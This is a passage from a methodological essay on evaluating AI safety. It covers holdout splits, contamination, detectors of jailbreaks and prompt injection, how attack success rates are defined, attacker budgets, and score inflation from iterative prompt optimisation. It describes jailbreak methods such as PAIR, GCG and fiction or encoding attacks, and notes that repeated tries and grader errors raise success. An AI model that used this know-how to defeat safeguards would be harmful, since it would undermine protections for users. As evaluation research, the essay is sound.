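| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 27 |
| Below 0.65 | 113 |

In the two closest matches, the test prompt was a request for passages from a novel, and the training prompt named another book in the same series. These prompts are effectively duplicates if the test measures whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, but not if it measures whether the model can recite a given book.

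Preeti and colleagues also compared their training prompts with two outside benchmarks, this time by shared words. All 100 JailbreakBench prompts had a close match because they had deliberately included JailbreakBench in the training data. They therefore don't treat it as a held-out test, although their models refused all 100 prompts. In the other benchmark, StrongREJECT, 26 of the 313 prompts had a close match. Overlap with training data is contamination, but the same comparison can also detect overlap between a development set and a holdout.

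### A benchmark that keeps families whole

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, designed their split around families from the start. Their benchmark tests whether an AI tutor keeps correcting a student's mistake when the student pushes back. Each of the 360 families covers one misconception, such as a common error about force and motion. The student expresses it at one of three levels of confidence and applies one of three kinds of pressure, so each family has nine variants and the benchmark has 3,240 dialogues.

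Kasneci and Kasneci put 108 families in the development set and 252 in the test set, with the same proportion from each of six school subjects. They used the development set to refine the grading rules. A random split of the dialogues would have put variants of almost every misconception on both sides.

The misconceptions in the test set are new, but the wording of the pressure comes from fixed lists of templates that all families share. Grading rules that fit these templates unusually well would therefore look good on the test set too. One language model also wrote all the families, so the test can't measure how the results would change with misconceptions from another model or from real students.

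The margins of error appear to be calculated as if replies in the same family were independent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to 17.9% of attempts to defend a mistake with advanced jargon, with a margin of 2.7 points. That margin would be right for about 756 independent replies, but the replies come from 252 misconceptions, each presented at three levels of confidence. If replies in a family have a correlation of 0.5, the margin should be about 3.9 points. Kasneci and Kasneci report that failures within a subject are concentrated in a few families, so the correlation is probably substantial.

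### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much scores fall when the test prompts come from a new source. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The harmless ones included ordinary questions and business emails.

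The detector was a probe, a simple statistical model that uses the internal activity of a language model processing a prompt to estimate whether the prompt is malicious. Fomin first tested it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then trained a new probe for each dataset on the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. Two of the 18 datasets used the same password task, so Fomin merged them for this test, leaving 17.

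With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with the dataset left out. Given a random malicious prompt and a random harmless one, the probe therefore ranked them the wrong way round 0.4% of the time in the easier test and 8.8% in the harder one. The gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points across four language models:

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Dataset left out | Gap, in points |
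|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Official test sets did no better than random splits. Six of the datasets have their own test sets, and the probe's AUC on these was 0.997. When Fomin left each of those datasets out of training entirely, accuracy on it was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower than on its official test set. The two accuracies come from partly different samples, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point difference.

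The probe may do well in ordinary cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector that can identify those datasets can label their prompts correctly from the source alone. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset from the same kind of internal activity, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But one-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

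Fomin also looked for dataset shortcuts, meaning features that help the detector only because of particular datasets in the training data. Fomin broke the language model's activity into more interpretable features and took the 50 with the largest weights in the detector. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets cut its weight by more than half. By this measure, 28% of the features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma, though the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable cutoffs. Removing the shortcuts hardly changed the detector's performance, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

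*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that such detectors learn surface features. It found that probes for malicious prompts rely on the form of instructions and on trigger words, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. The first six were training the detector to hide a prompt's source, weighting datasets or attack categories differently (three versions), balancing malicious and harmless prompts, and deleting the shortcut features. The best of these raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. The seventh, removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a source therefore seems to overlap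 with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

The size of the 8.4-point gap is somewhat uncertain. The 0.912 AUC comes from comparing scores across 17 separately trained probes, so part of the drop could come from some probes giving higher scores than others overall. Comparing prompts only within a single left-out dataset avoids this, and those AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Other flaws make the gap look too small. About 10% of prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in other datasets, so some left-out prompts weren't new to the probe. For the models other than Llama, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its accuracy on left-out datasets, which is a small case of holdout leakage.

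These gaps apply to trained detectors, which can fit thousands of parameters to the quirks of a dataset. An evaluator who only picks one of 20 attacks has far less room to overfit, so the gap will usually be smaller. For an automatic optimiser that rewrites prompts hundreds of times, the room to overfit is somewhere in between.

### How finance separates overlapping data

Finance researchers have a similar problem because observations close together in time are related. Marcos López de Prado described the standard remedies in the 2018 textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*.

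Suppose a researcher has 600 days of prices and wants to predict the return over the next 10 days. The observation for day 95 depends on prices up to day 105, and the observation for day 101 depends on prices from day 101 to day 111, so the two overlap on days 101 to 105. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the training data contains part of the test answer.

Purging removes this overlap. If days 101 to 200 are the test period, the researcher deletes days 91 to 100 from the training data, because their 10-day returns run into the test period. The researcher also deletes days 201 to 210, because the returns for the last test days run into them.

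An embargo is an extra gap after the test period. Market data are somewhat correlated over time, and a model's inputs often include recent averages, so the days just after the purged ones still contain some information about the test period. López de Prado suggests that a gap of about 1% of the data is often enough, which here means also deleting days 211 to 216. No embargo is needed before the test period, because a trader at the start of that period would have had the earlier data.

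Ordinary cross-validation tests each day once, so it gives one simulated trading history. Combinatorial purged cross-validation gives several:

1. Divide the 600 days into six consecutive groups of 100.
2. List every way to hold out two of the six groups. There are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15.
3. For each of these 15 splits, purge and embargo the training data around both test groups, train on what remains of the other four, and record the predictions for the two test groups.
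4. Join the predictions into complete histories. The 15 splits test two groups each, which makes 30 tested groups. Each of the six groups therefore has five sets of predictions, enough for five histories that cover all 600 days.

In general, holding out k of N groups gives C(N, k) splits, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups from N. These splits give C(N, k) × k / N histories, which López de Prado calls paths. The table shows one way to build the five paths. "1+2" means the split that holds out groups 1 and 2. Each split appears twice because it tests two groups.

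| Group | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | Path 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 1+5 | 1+6 |
| 2 | 1+2 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 2+5 | 2+6 |
| 3 | 1+3 | 2+3 | 3+4 | 3+5 | 3+6 |
| 4 | 1+4 | 2+4 | 3+4 | 4+5 | 4+6 |
| 5 | 1+5 | 2+5 | 3+5 | 4+5 | 5+6 |
| 6 | 1+6 | 2+6 | 3+6 | 4+6 | 5+6 |

The researcher can then calculate five Sharpe ratios instead of one and see how much they vary with the training data. The five ratios aren't independent, though, because all five paths cover the same 600 days.

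### From time to similarity

For prompts, purging means choosing the holdout first and then deleting every development prompt that is too similar to any holdout prompt. This avoids the problem of long chains, because the evaluator deletes only direct matches instead of merging prompts into clusters. However, purging discards data, while clustering keeps every prompt.

For prompts, an embargo is a wider margin around the holdout, meant to catch relationships that the similarity measure may have missed. An evaluator who purges development prompts whose similarity to a holdout prompt is above 0.80 could also delete those between 0.65 and 0.80, or those that share an author or generating model with a holdout prompt. The margin has to surround the holdout on all sides because similarity, unlike time, has no direction. In the HarmBench comparison by Preeti and colleagues, four of the 144 held-out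 requests had a match above 0.80 and 31 had one above 0.65, so the wider margin would have affected about a fifth of the holdout.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation needs six groups of whole families, or six source datasets. For each of the 15 splits, the evaluator purges the four development groups of prompts related to the other two, repeats the entire selection using only what remains in those four, and scores the winner on the other two. This takes no new model runs if the trial ledger has a verdict for every candidate on every prompt. (A later method for estimating overfitting also recombines blocks of data, but it measures how the winner ranks.) The cross-validation works only if the selection follows a fixed rule, because a person who has revised a prompt after reading replies from all six groups can't redo the revision as if they had seen only four.

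The best attack or grader may also differ across the 15 splits. The result then measures how well the selection method works, not how good any single attack or grader is. To report a score for the final choice, the evaluator still needs a holdout that was not used in any of the splits.

When two sources are closely related, holding out both at once can reveal leakage that holding out one at a time misses. In Fomin's study, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench combined was 71.1% when each was left out separately. It dropped to 44.6% when Fomin left out both, because training on either dataset had helped the detector classify the other.

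The finance methods rely on a clear boundary that prompts usually lack. A researcher can tell exactly which 10-day returns overlap with the test period and purge them, but a similarity score of 0.80 doesn't settle whether two prompts should stay together. Nor is 0.80 on one measure comparable with 0.80 on another. The threshold is therefore a judgement, and an evaluator should fix it before looking at holdout results so that those results can't influence the choice. Reporting results at two or three thresholds lets readers see whether the choice matters.

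Most prompt sets have no useful time order. Jailbreaks with known dates are an exception, so the evaluator can make choices using the older ones and test those choices on the newer ones.

### Deciding how different the holdout should be

A holdout from the same source can be much too easy. In one experiment by Preeti and colleagues, models trained on 256 HarmBench requests refused at least 99% of 144 others. When the researchers replaced the HarmBench training requests with about 500 from AdvBench, the models refused at most 3% of HarmBench requests.

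The drop did not occur in a larger model with more varied training data, which still refused all 144 requests when trained without the HarmBench material. But its training set still included JailbreakBench, which takes some of its requests from TDC/HarmBench, so excluding HarmBench by name may not have removed all of its requests.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot unsafe actions by AI agents, using one dataset and three of the ten subject areas of another, ASB. Its accuracy was 95% on the other seven areas of ASB, but 85% and 92% on two new datasets. The gap is wider when the model is compared with other detectors, which partly allows for some datasets being harder than others. It beat the best of them by 29 points on the new areas of ASB, but by only 3 and 12 points on the new datasets. Training on part of a dataset evidently helps a lot with the rest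 of it.

But leaving out a whole source can make the test too hard. A company whose detector will mostly receive the same kinds of messages it was trained on doesn't need to know how it performs on completely different ones. A source may also be the only one with a certain kind of attack, so leaving it out means testing the detector on a kind of attack that was absent from its training data. This is a reasonable way to measure performance on new attacks, but it gives a poor estimate of everyday performance.

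Definitions of harm can also differ between sources. Fomin's detector caught only 42.8% of HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training, compared with 90.8% of AdvBench. HarmBench includes many requests for copyrighted text, which made up 44 of the 144 HarmBench prompts that Preeti and colleagues held out. A detector trained on other datasets is unlikely to have learned to flag a request for song lyrics as malicious, so part of its low score may reflect a different definition of harm rather than a failure to generalise.

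Testing on held-out sources can also be too lenient. Fomin notes that the test understates the problem when the datasets were made in similar ways, and that it doesn't measure how the detector handles attackers who adapt to it. With few sources, the average is also imprecise, however many prompts each source has. Accuracy on Fomin's 17 datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, so adding or removing a few could noticeably change the average.

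For most safety evaluations, the sensible main result is the score on new requests, with all versions of a request kept on the same side of the split. An evaluator who also claims that the result holds for new attacks or new sources needs a separate score on held-out attacks or sources.

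## Choosing attacks and measuring them on requests they were not chosen on

After carefully splitting off new requests to test on, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. Researchers use "attack success rate" for at least four different quantities, and the same attacks on the same model can score 30% on one and over 80% on another.

### Four quantities with the same name

Suppose an evaluator has three attacks, and harmful requests fall into four equally common groups. The attacks have these chances of success in a single try:

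| Attack | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Write p(a, x) for the chance that attack a succeeds on request x in one try. If separate tries are independent, the four quantities are the averages of these formulas over new requests:

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
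|---|---|---|
| One attack, fixed in advance | p(a, x) | 30% for B |
| The best of several attacks, chosen once | p(a*, x), where a* had the highest score on the development set | 40% if a* is A |
| The best of K attacks for each request | 1 − [1 − p(1, x)] × … × [1 − p(K, x)] | 69% for all three |
| One attack, tried N times | 1 − [1 − p(a, x)]^N | 60% for A, tried three times |

With ten tries per request, attack A would reach 83% without being any better than before.

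Reaching 69% also takes several tries per request, because the evaluator can only find out which attack suits a request by trying all three. An attacker who knew the best attack for each request in advance and tried only that one would succeed 50% of the time.

"Success over several attempts" can also mean success in all of them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this stricter definition, which changes the last formula to p(a, x)^N. With three tries, attack A's success rate is then 21% instead of 60%.

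Real attacks show gaps just as large. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine settings of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps revising a request in response to the target's replies. They used 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The average success rate across settings was 39.7%, the best setting's was 69%, and at least one setting worked on 88% of the requests. The researchers also tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. The average success rate was 15.9%, the best was 81%, and at least one setting worked on every request.

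Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend reporting all three numbers. But the average depends on which settings the evaluator includes, and adding 36 useless settings to the code attack would halve its average. They also picked the best settings on the same 100 requests they used to score them, so the best scores are in-sample.

By the paper's definition, the winning setting of the code attack leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" is ordinary English. The 81% score may therefore mostly measure how readily Mistral-7B answers plain requests, which is why an evaluator should always test those too.

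### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues liken an attack's success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. It would be a mistake to call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. They argue that researchers often make the same mistake when comparing attacks.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately estimate its own probability. To check these conditions, an evaluator must first specify what counts as a violation, which requests an attacker would make, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several tries combine into one success.

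Their main example of incoherence is the comparison mentioned earlier, in which one attack got 392 responses per request and the other got one. The first attack, Generation Exploitation, changes only the model's sampling settings. Its developers drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B. They reported 31% for GCG, which spends 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request and then gets one reply. But a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produces during its search.

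They then checked whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly above zero on others. Raising the chance per try from zero to 2% increases the chance of at least one success in 49 tries from zero to 63%.

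Repeating a plain request may work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each, the best reached 88% on this model and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is little reason to count a method as an attack if it doesn't clearly beat plain repetition.

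Comparing two rates with the same definition can still be invalid. The grader may make more errors on one system than on the other, as in the earlier example of two equally safe systems. Some requests labelled "harmful" are harmless. The 160 requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps and ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of those ten, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. They also warn against comparing rates across categories of harm, because one category may have easier requests than another.

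### Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues gave the eight attacks very different numbers of tries. The attack that wraps requests in fiction got one reply per request, the translation attacks got four, and one that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25. Translation ranked first under two of the graders but last under the language-model grader, which favoured a persuasion attack.

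Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of tries for two of the attacks on one model, Vicuna-7B, and scored them with the language-model grader:

| Attack | Original set-up | Success rate | Revised set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1 reply | 32% | 5 replies | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches, up to 25 replies | 64% | 1 search, up to 5 replies | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. They ran each version once and claim no statistical significance, but with 50 requests, each rate has a standard error of only 5 to 7 points, so chance in the sample of requests can't explain an 82-point swing. The numbers of replies and starting points fell together, so it's less clear how much each contributed to rewriting's decline.

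The fiction attack's gain also shows why one can't calculate the effect of repeated tries from the average success rate. If every request had a 32% chance of success per try, five tries would succeed 85% of the time. The measured rate was 66%, as one would expect if some requests were easy for the attack and others nearly impossible.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests 100 times to Llama 2 7B without any attack, at the default temperature of the software they used. In the main tests, no grader had counted any successes when the model replied once to each request without an attack. With 100 replies, keyword matching counted a success on every request, the trained classifier on 80% and the language-model grader on 50%.

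The 100% means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those replies were incoherent. Even the 50% could be too high, because each extra reply gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 100 replies per request would produce a false success on about half of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies themselves and put the true figure at about 42%. Their check was informal, but it suggests that most of the successes were real and that a single refusal is weak evidence of what the model will do if asked again.

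Beyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report attacks that get one try separately from attacks that get many, and should have people check the apparent successes of the many-try attacks. Evaluators need to know how often the grader finds at least one false success among all the replies to a request, not just its error rate on single replies.

### Real attackers choose their best attack too

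There is a case for leaving the winner's score uncorrected, because real attackers don't pick their attacks at random. Computer security has a long tradition of judging defences by the worst case. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. They found that defences that looked strong against fixed sets of attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to the defence. NIST likewise concluded from its experiments on hijacking AI agents that testing over several attempts may be more realistic.

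The objection is correct that an evaluation should include the attacker's choice of attack. To measure what the attacker gains by choosing, the evaluator should choose an attack the way an attacker would, on one set of requests, and then test it on a different set. The chosen attack's score on the development set doesn't measure that gain. In the earlier example of 20 equally good attacks, the top scorer gets 42% on the development set but 30% on new requests, so an attacker gains nothing by picking it.

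Luck helps an attacker who wants one particular answer and can keep trying. If the fourteenth try produces the answer, the attacker has it, even if the same prompt would usually fail. Success rates for the best attack on each request and for repeated tries should therefore include these successes. The winner's curse doesn't inflate these rates as long as nobody used the test requests to decide which attacks to include or how many tries to allow.

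A single confirmed violation proves that a defence can fail, however many attacks the evaluator tried first, so showing this doesn't require a holdout. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore exclude this kind of red-teaming from their criticism. Evaluators do need a holdout to claim that they know how often an attack works, or that one system is safer than another.

What to hold out depends on what the attacker can practise on:

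| The attacker can practise on | What must be new in the final test |
|---|---|
| The target system, with other requests | The requests |
| Other systems, with the same requests | The systems |
| Other systems, with other requests | Both |
| The target system, with the same request | Neither, but the search settings must come from other requests |

*Jailbroken* (2023) is an early example of testing attacks on new requests. It compared many attacks on a small curated set and then ran the top three on 317 other prompts. The best single attack succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude v1.3. Picking the best attack for each prompt raised these rates to 96% and 99%, respectively.

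Testing an attack on new systems can matter even more than testing it on new requests. In the same results, one of the three attacks worked on 86% of the prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. An evaluator who chose that attack on GPT-4 and then tested it on thousands of new requests to GPT-4 would not have learned that it failed on Claude.

The last row of the table applies to attacks such as PAIR, which search for a new prompt for each request. The search is part of the attack, so the evaluator can run it on the holdout requests. The evaluator must still use other requests to choose the attack's templates, the number of rounds and anything else that a person sets.

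### Fixing the attacker's budget

Nobody can simulate an attacker with unlimited resources, so every measured rate applies to a particular budget, and a stronger attacker may do better. An evaluator should fix the budget before seeing any results. Nguyen and colleagues found that two attacks swapped rank when the number of tries changed, so an evaluator who picks that number afterward can make either attack look stronger.

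Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. But "the same budget" could mean the same number of replies or the same amount of computing. By their figures, GCG with its usual settings runs the target model about 256,000 times to prepare one prompt, then asks for a single reply. PAIR may ask for up to 60 replies, but generating these and the revised prompts takes only about 60,000 runs (a model runs once for each token, or word fragment, that it writes). PAIR therefore uses up to 60 times as many replies as GCG but less than a quarter of the computing.

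The right measure depends on what would stop a real attacker. Someone using a commercial service may lose their account after a few suspicious requests, so the number of replies matters most, whereas someone with a downloaded model can send as many requests as their computing power allows. The evaluator also needs to fix the attacker's access to the model, the number of separate searches, and the rule for stopping. If the attacker stops at the first success, for example, the evaluator should specify who or what recognises that success, since a real attacker may not have the evaluator's grader.

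It's best to report the success rate at several budgets, such as one, five, 25 and 100 tries, next to the rate for plain requests at the same budgets. This lets readers see how much of the success comes from the attack and how much from repeated tries.

Large budgets are expensive to test directly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates them from a small number of tries per request. It gives each request its own chance of success and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Once the evaluator has fitted the parameters, the expected success rate within N tries is

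1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function.

The result depends heavily on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose the average chance per try is 1%. If every request has exactly that chance, 100 tries will succeed on 63% of requests. If instead α is 0.1 and β is 9.9, the average is still 1% but most requests have a chance very close to zero, and 100 tries will succeed on only about 22%. With only a few tries per request, an evaluator can't easily distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a thousand, so the evaluator should check the estimate by running the full budget on at least some requests.

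### Splitting attacks, requests and systems

An evaluator can combine these precautions as follows:

1. Describe the attacker, including their access, their budget and what they can practise on.
2. Split the requests by family and the systems by underlying model. To test a defence, split the attacks too, according to how they work.
3. Run all candidate attacks and settings on the development requests and development systems only, and enter every verdict in the trial ledger.
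4. Fix the chosen attack or attacks, their order, the number of tries, the stopping rule and the grader.
5. Run this fixed procedure on the holdout, and run plain requests with the same number of tries.
6. Use the combination of requests and systems that matches the claim as the main result.

Rerunning the winning attack on the development requests and collecting new replies also helps separate two sources of inflation. Suppose the attack scored 45% during development, but scores 40% on new replies to the same requests and 32% on new requests. About 5 points of the inflation came from lucky replies, and about 8 came from choosing an attack that happened to suit the development requests. The evaluator can't break down a change between systems this way, because one system may be safer than another.

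*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provided an early version of such a split, with a larger development set than the 15 or so prompts that MLCommons later used. It divides 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, with a similar mix of types in each. Developers of attacks and defences may not tune on the test behaviours or on reworded versions of them. An attack may search automatically for a prompt for each test behaviour, but researchers may not adjust its settings by hand for each one.

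Mazeika and colleagues also supply one grader for development and another for the final test. Several earlier attacks had used the same grader to guide their search and to report the result, which rewards prompts that exploit the grader's mistakes. On about 600 labelled replies, the development grader made 51 errors and the test grader made 41, with 26 in common. If the errors were independent, only three or four would be shared. Mazeika and colleagues considered the two graders distinct enough, but the development grader makes more than half of the test grader's mistakes, so an attack that fools one will often fool the other. Their related training data probably explains part of the overlap.

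HarmBench doesn't hold out systems or attacks for testing. One attack in its comparison optimises a string on four open models, and all four are among the 33 systems tested. The same paper introduced R2D2, the defence described earlier that held up poorly against a different kind of attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against GCG and reported record robustness against GCG on new behaviours.

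Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, held out models instead of requests. They used existing attacks to turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of prompts, tested these on four small models, and picked the 500 that worked on the most models. The chosen prompts also worked better on ten other models, where they succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the pool.

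But part of the gain came from dropping difficult requests. The 500 winning prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests. When Zhang and colleagues instead picked the best prompts for each request, so that all 200 were included, the success rate was 73.3%. With this second selection, at least one prompt worked for 85.4% of the requests on an average model, compared with 66.9% for the first. An evaluator who compared only success rates would have preferred the first selection, even though it exposed fewer weaknesses.

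Some of the ten models were newer or larger relatives of the four used for selection. To check whether this affected the scores, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama models and then without the Gemma models. The success rates on four related systems fell by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, so the effect was small. The test didn't measure how the attacks would do on requests outside the original 200.

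To test a defence, the evaluator should also keep some kinds of attack away from the people who build it. Held-out attacks alone aren't enough, because they aren't adapted to the defence. Once the developers have finalised the defence, an attacker should get access to it, use the development requests to adapt the attacks to it for as long as the budget allows, and then run them on the holdout requests. The attacker doesn't need to see the holdout requests to adapt the attacks.

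## Revising prompts, graders and thresholds against a fixed test set

An evaluator who picks the best of 20 attacks written in advance uses the test data once. Many evaluators instead look at where a prompt failed, rewrite it, score the new version on the same requests, and repeat. They use the data in every round, and chance gains can accumulate across rounds.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 replies with human labels and tries 20 extra rules for a grader. Each rule changes the verdict on four replies that no other rule affects. All 20 rules are worthless, so each changed verdict is as likely to become wrong as right. If the evaluator tests the rules separately and adopts the best one, measured accuracy rises by about 1.7 percentage points on average. The most it could rise is 2 points, because no rule can correct more than four replies. If the evaluator instead adds the rules one at a time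 and keeps each one that raises accuracy, the grader gains about six rules and 7.5 points on average. Neither grader is more accurate than the original on new replies.

The number of prompts tried understates how much the test data influenced the final choice of prompt. Suppose an evaluator writes ten prompts, learning after each one only whether it beat the current best. Each result can lead to a different next prompt, so there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and 512 possible tenth prompts, or 1,023 possible prompts in all. The evaluator scores only ten of these, and which ten depends partly on the test data.

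Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, uses this kind of count to limit how far a score can go wrong. Take a score between 0 and 1 on N independently drawn items, and a search that has received k yes-or-no answers. The chance that any version's score exceeds its true value by more than the following amount is at most β:

√{[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N}

With β at 5% and ten rounds, the formula limits the inflation to 33 points for 50 requests and 10 points for 500. These are worst cases, and most searches will inflate the score less. But an evaluator who reads the failed replies learns much more than one yes or no per round, and the formula then gives no useful limit.

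### The keep-if-better loop

Hu and Tang measured how much luck builds up in practice. They had language models improve their own instructions in a loop:

1. Start with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."
2. Show the model the current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and ask for four rewrites.
3. Score the rewrites on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items.
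4. Keep the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction. Otherwise keep the current one. Repeat for 20 rounds.

Greedy acceptance means keeping any rewrite that scores higher. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The models were two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers also held out 600 items from the search. They planned the main study in advance and ran each combination below eight times.

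| Task and model | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the true gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 selection items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the held-out items fell slightly.

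The inflation grew with each stage of revision. With 16 items, and after subtracting the starting instruction's chance error, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten.

In these runs, the four failures shown to the model came from a separate pool. The selection set was used only to choose which rewrites to keep, and that was enough to produce all of this inflation. In earlier runs, where the model did see failures from the selection set, inflation in the last ten rounds was 16.5 points with 16 items and 7.3 with 64, compared with 13.6 and 7.2 in the main study. The two sets of runs differ in other ways too, but hiding the test items from whoever writes the prompts doesn't solve the problem.

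### What the selection model predicts

Hu and Tang also modelled a single round. As with attacks tested on the same requests, each rewrite's measured gain has a shared error and an individual one. If the items are fresh, the shared error averages zero, and the best rewrite's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

(noise share) × (spread) × κ.

The spread is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, excluding the error they share. The noise share is the fraction of their variance that comes from the individual errors. κ is the expected maximum used earlier for the equally good attacks, and it is 1.03 for four rewrites.

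Suppose the true gains from different rewrites have a standard deviation of 7 points, and measuring each gain on 16 items adds an error with the same standard deviation. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of 9.9 points, half of their variance is noise, and the largest measured gain is about 5 points too high. With 256 items, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1.75 points and the overestimate to 0.4.

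Keeping only rewrites that appear to improve the score overstates accuracy more when most rewrites are harmful. A rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 5 points, will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain overstates the true change by an average of 7.6 points. Harmful rewrites were common in these experiments. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

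For rewrites accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average excess of 9.0 points with 16 items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The actual averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The predictions agreed with the results only on average, and could be off by as much as 6 points for a single task.

The formula doesn't apply to later rounds, because the items have already been used. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites accepted against an already selected instruction were 5.2 points too high, while the formula would have given 9.7. The error was probably smaller because each new rewrite had to beat a score already raised by luck. These smaller errors still add to the existing inflation.

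### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA and MIPROv2 are two automatic prompt optimisers. GEPA repeatedly has a language model study failures on small batches of training items and write new prompts, then returns the prompt with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions at the start, 16 in this study, and searches among them. GEPA therefore keeps revising, while MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list. Hu and Tang ran both with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B:

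| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
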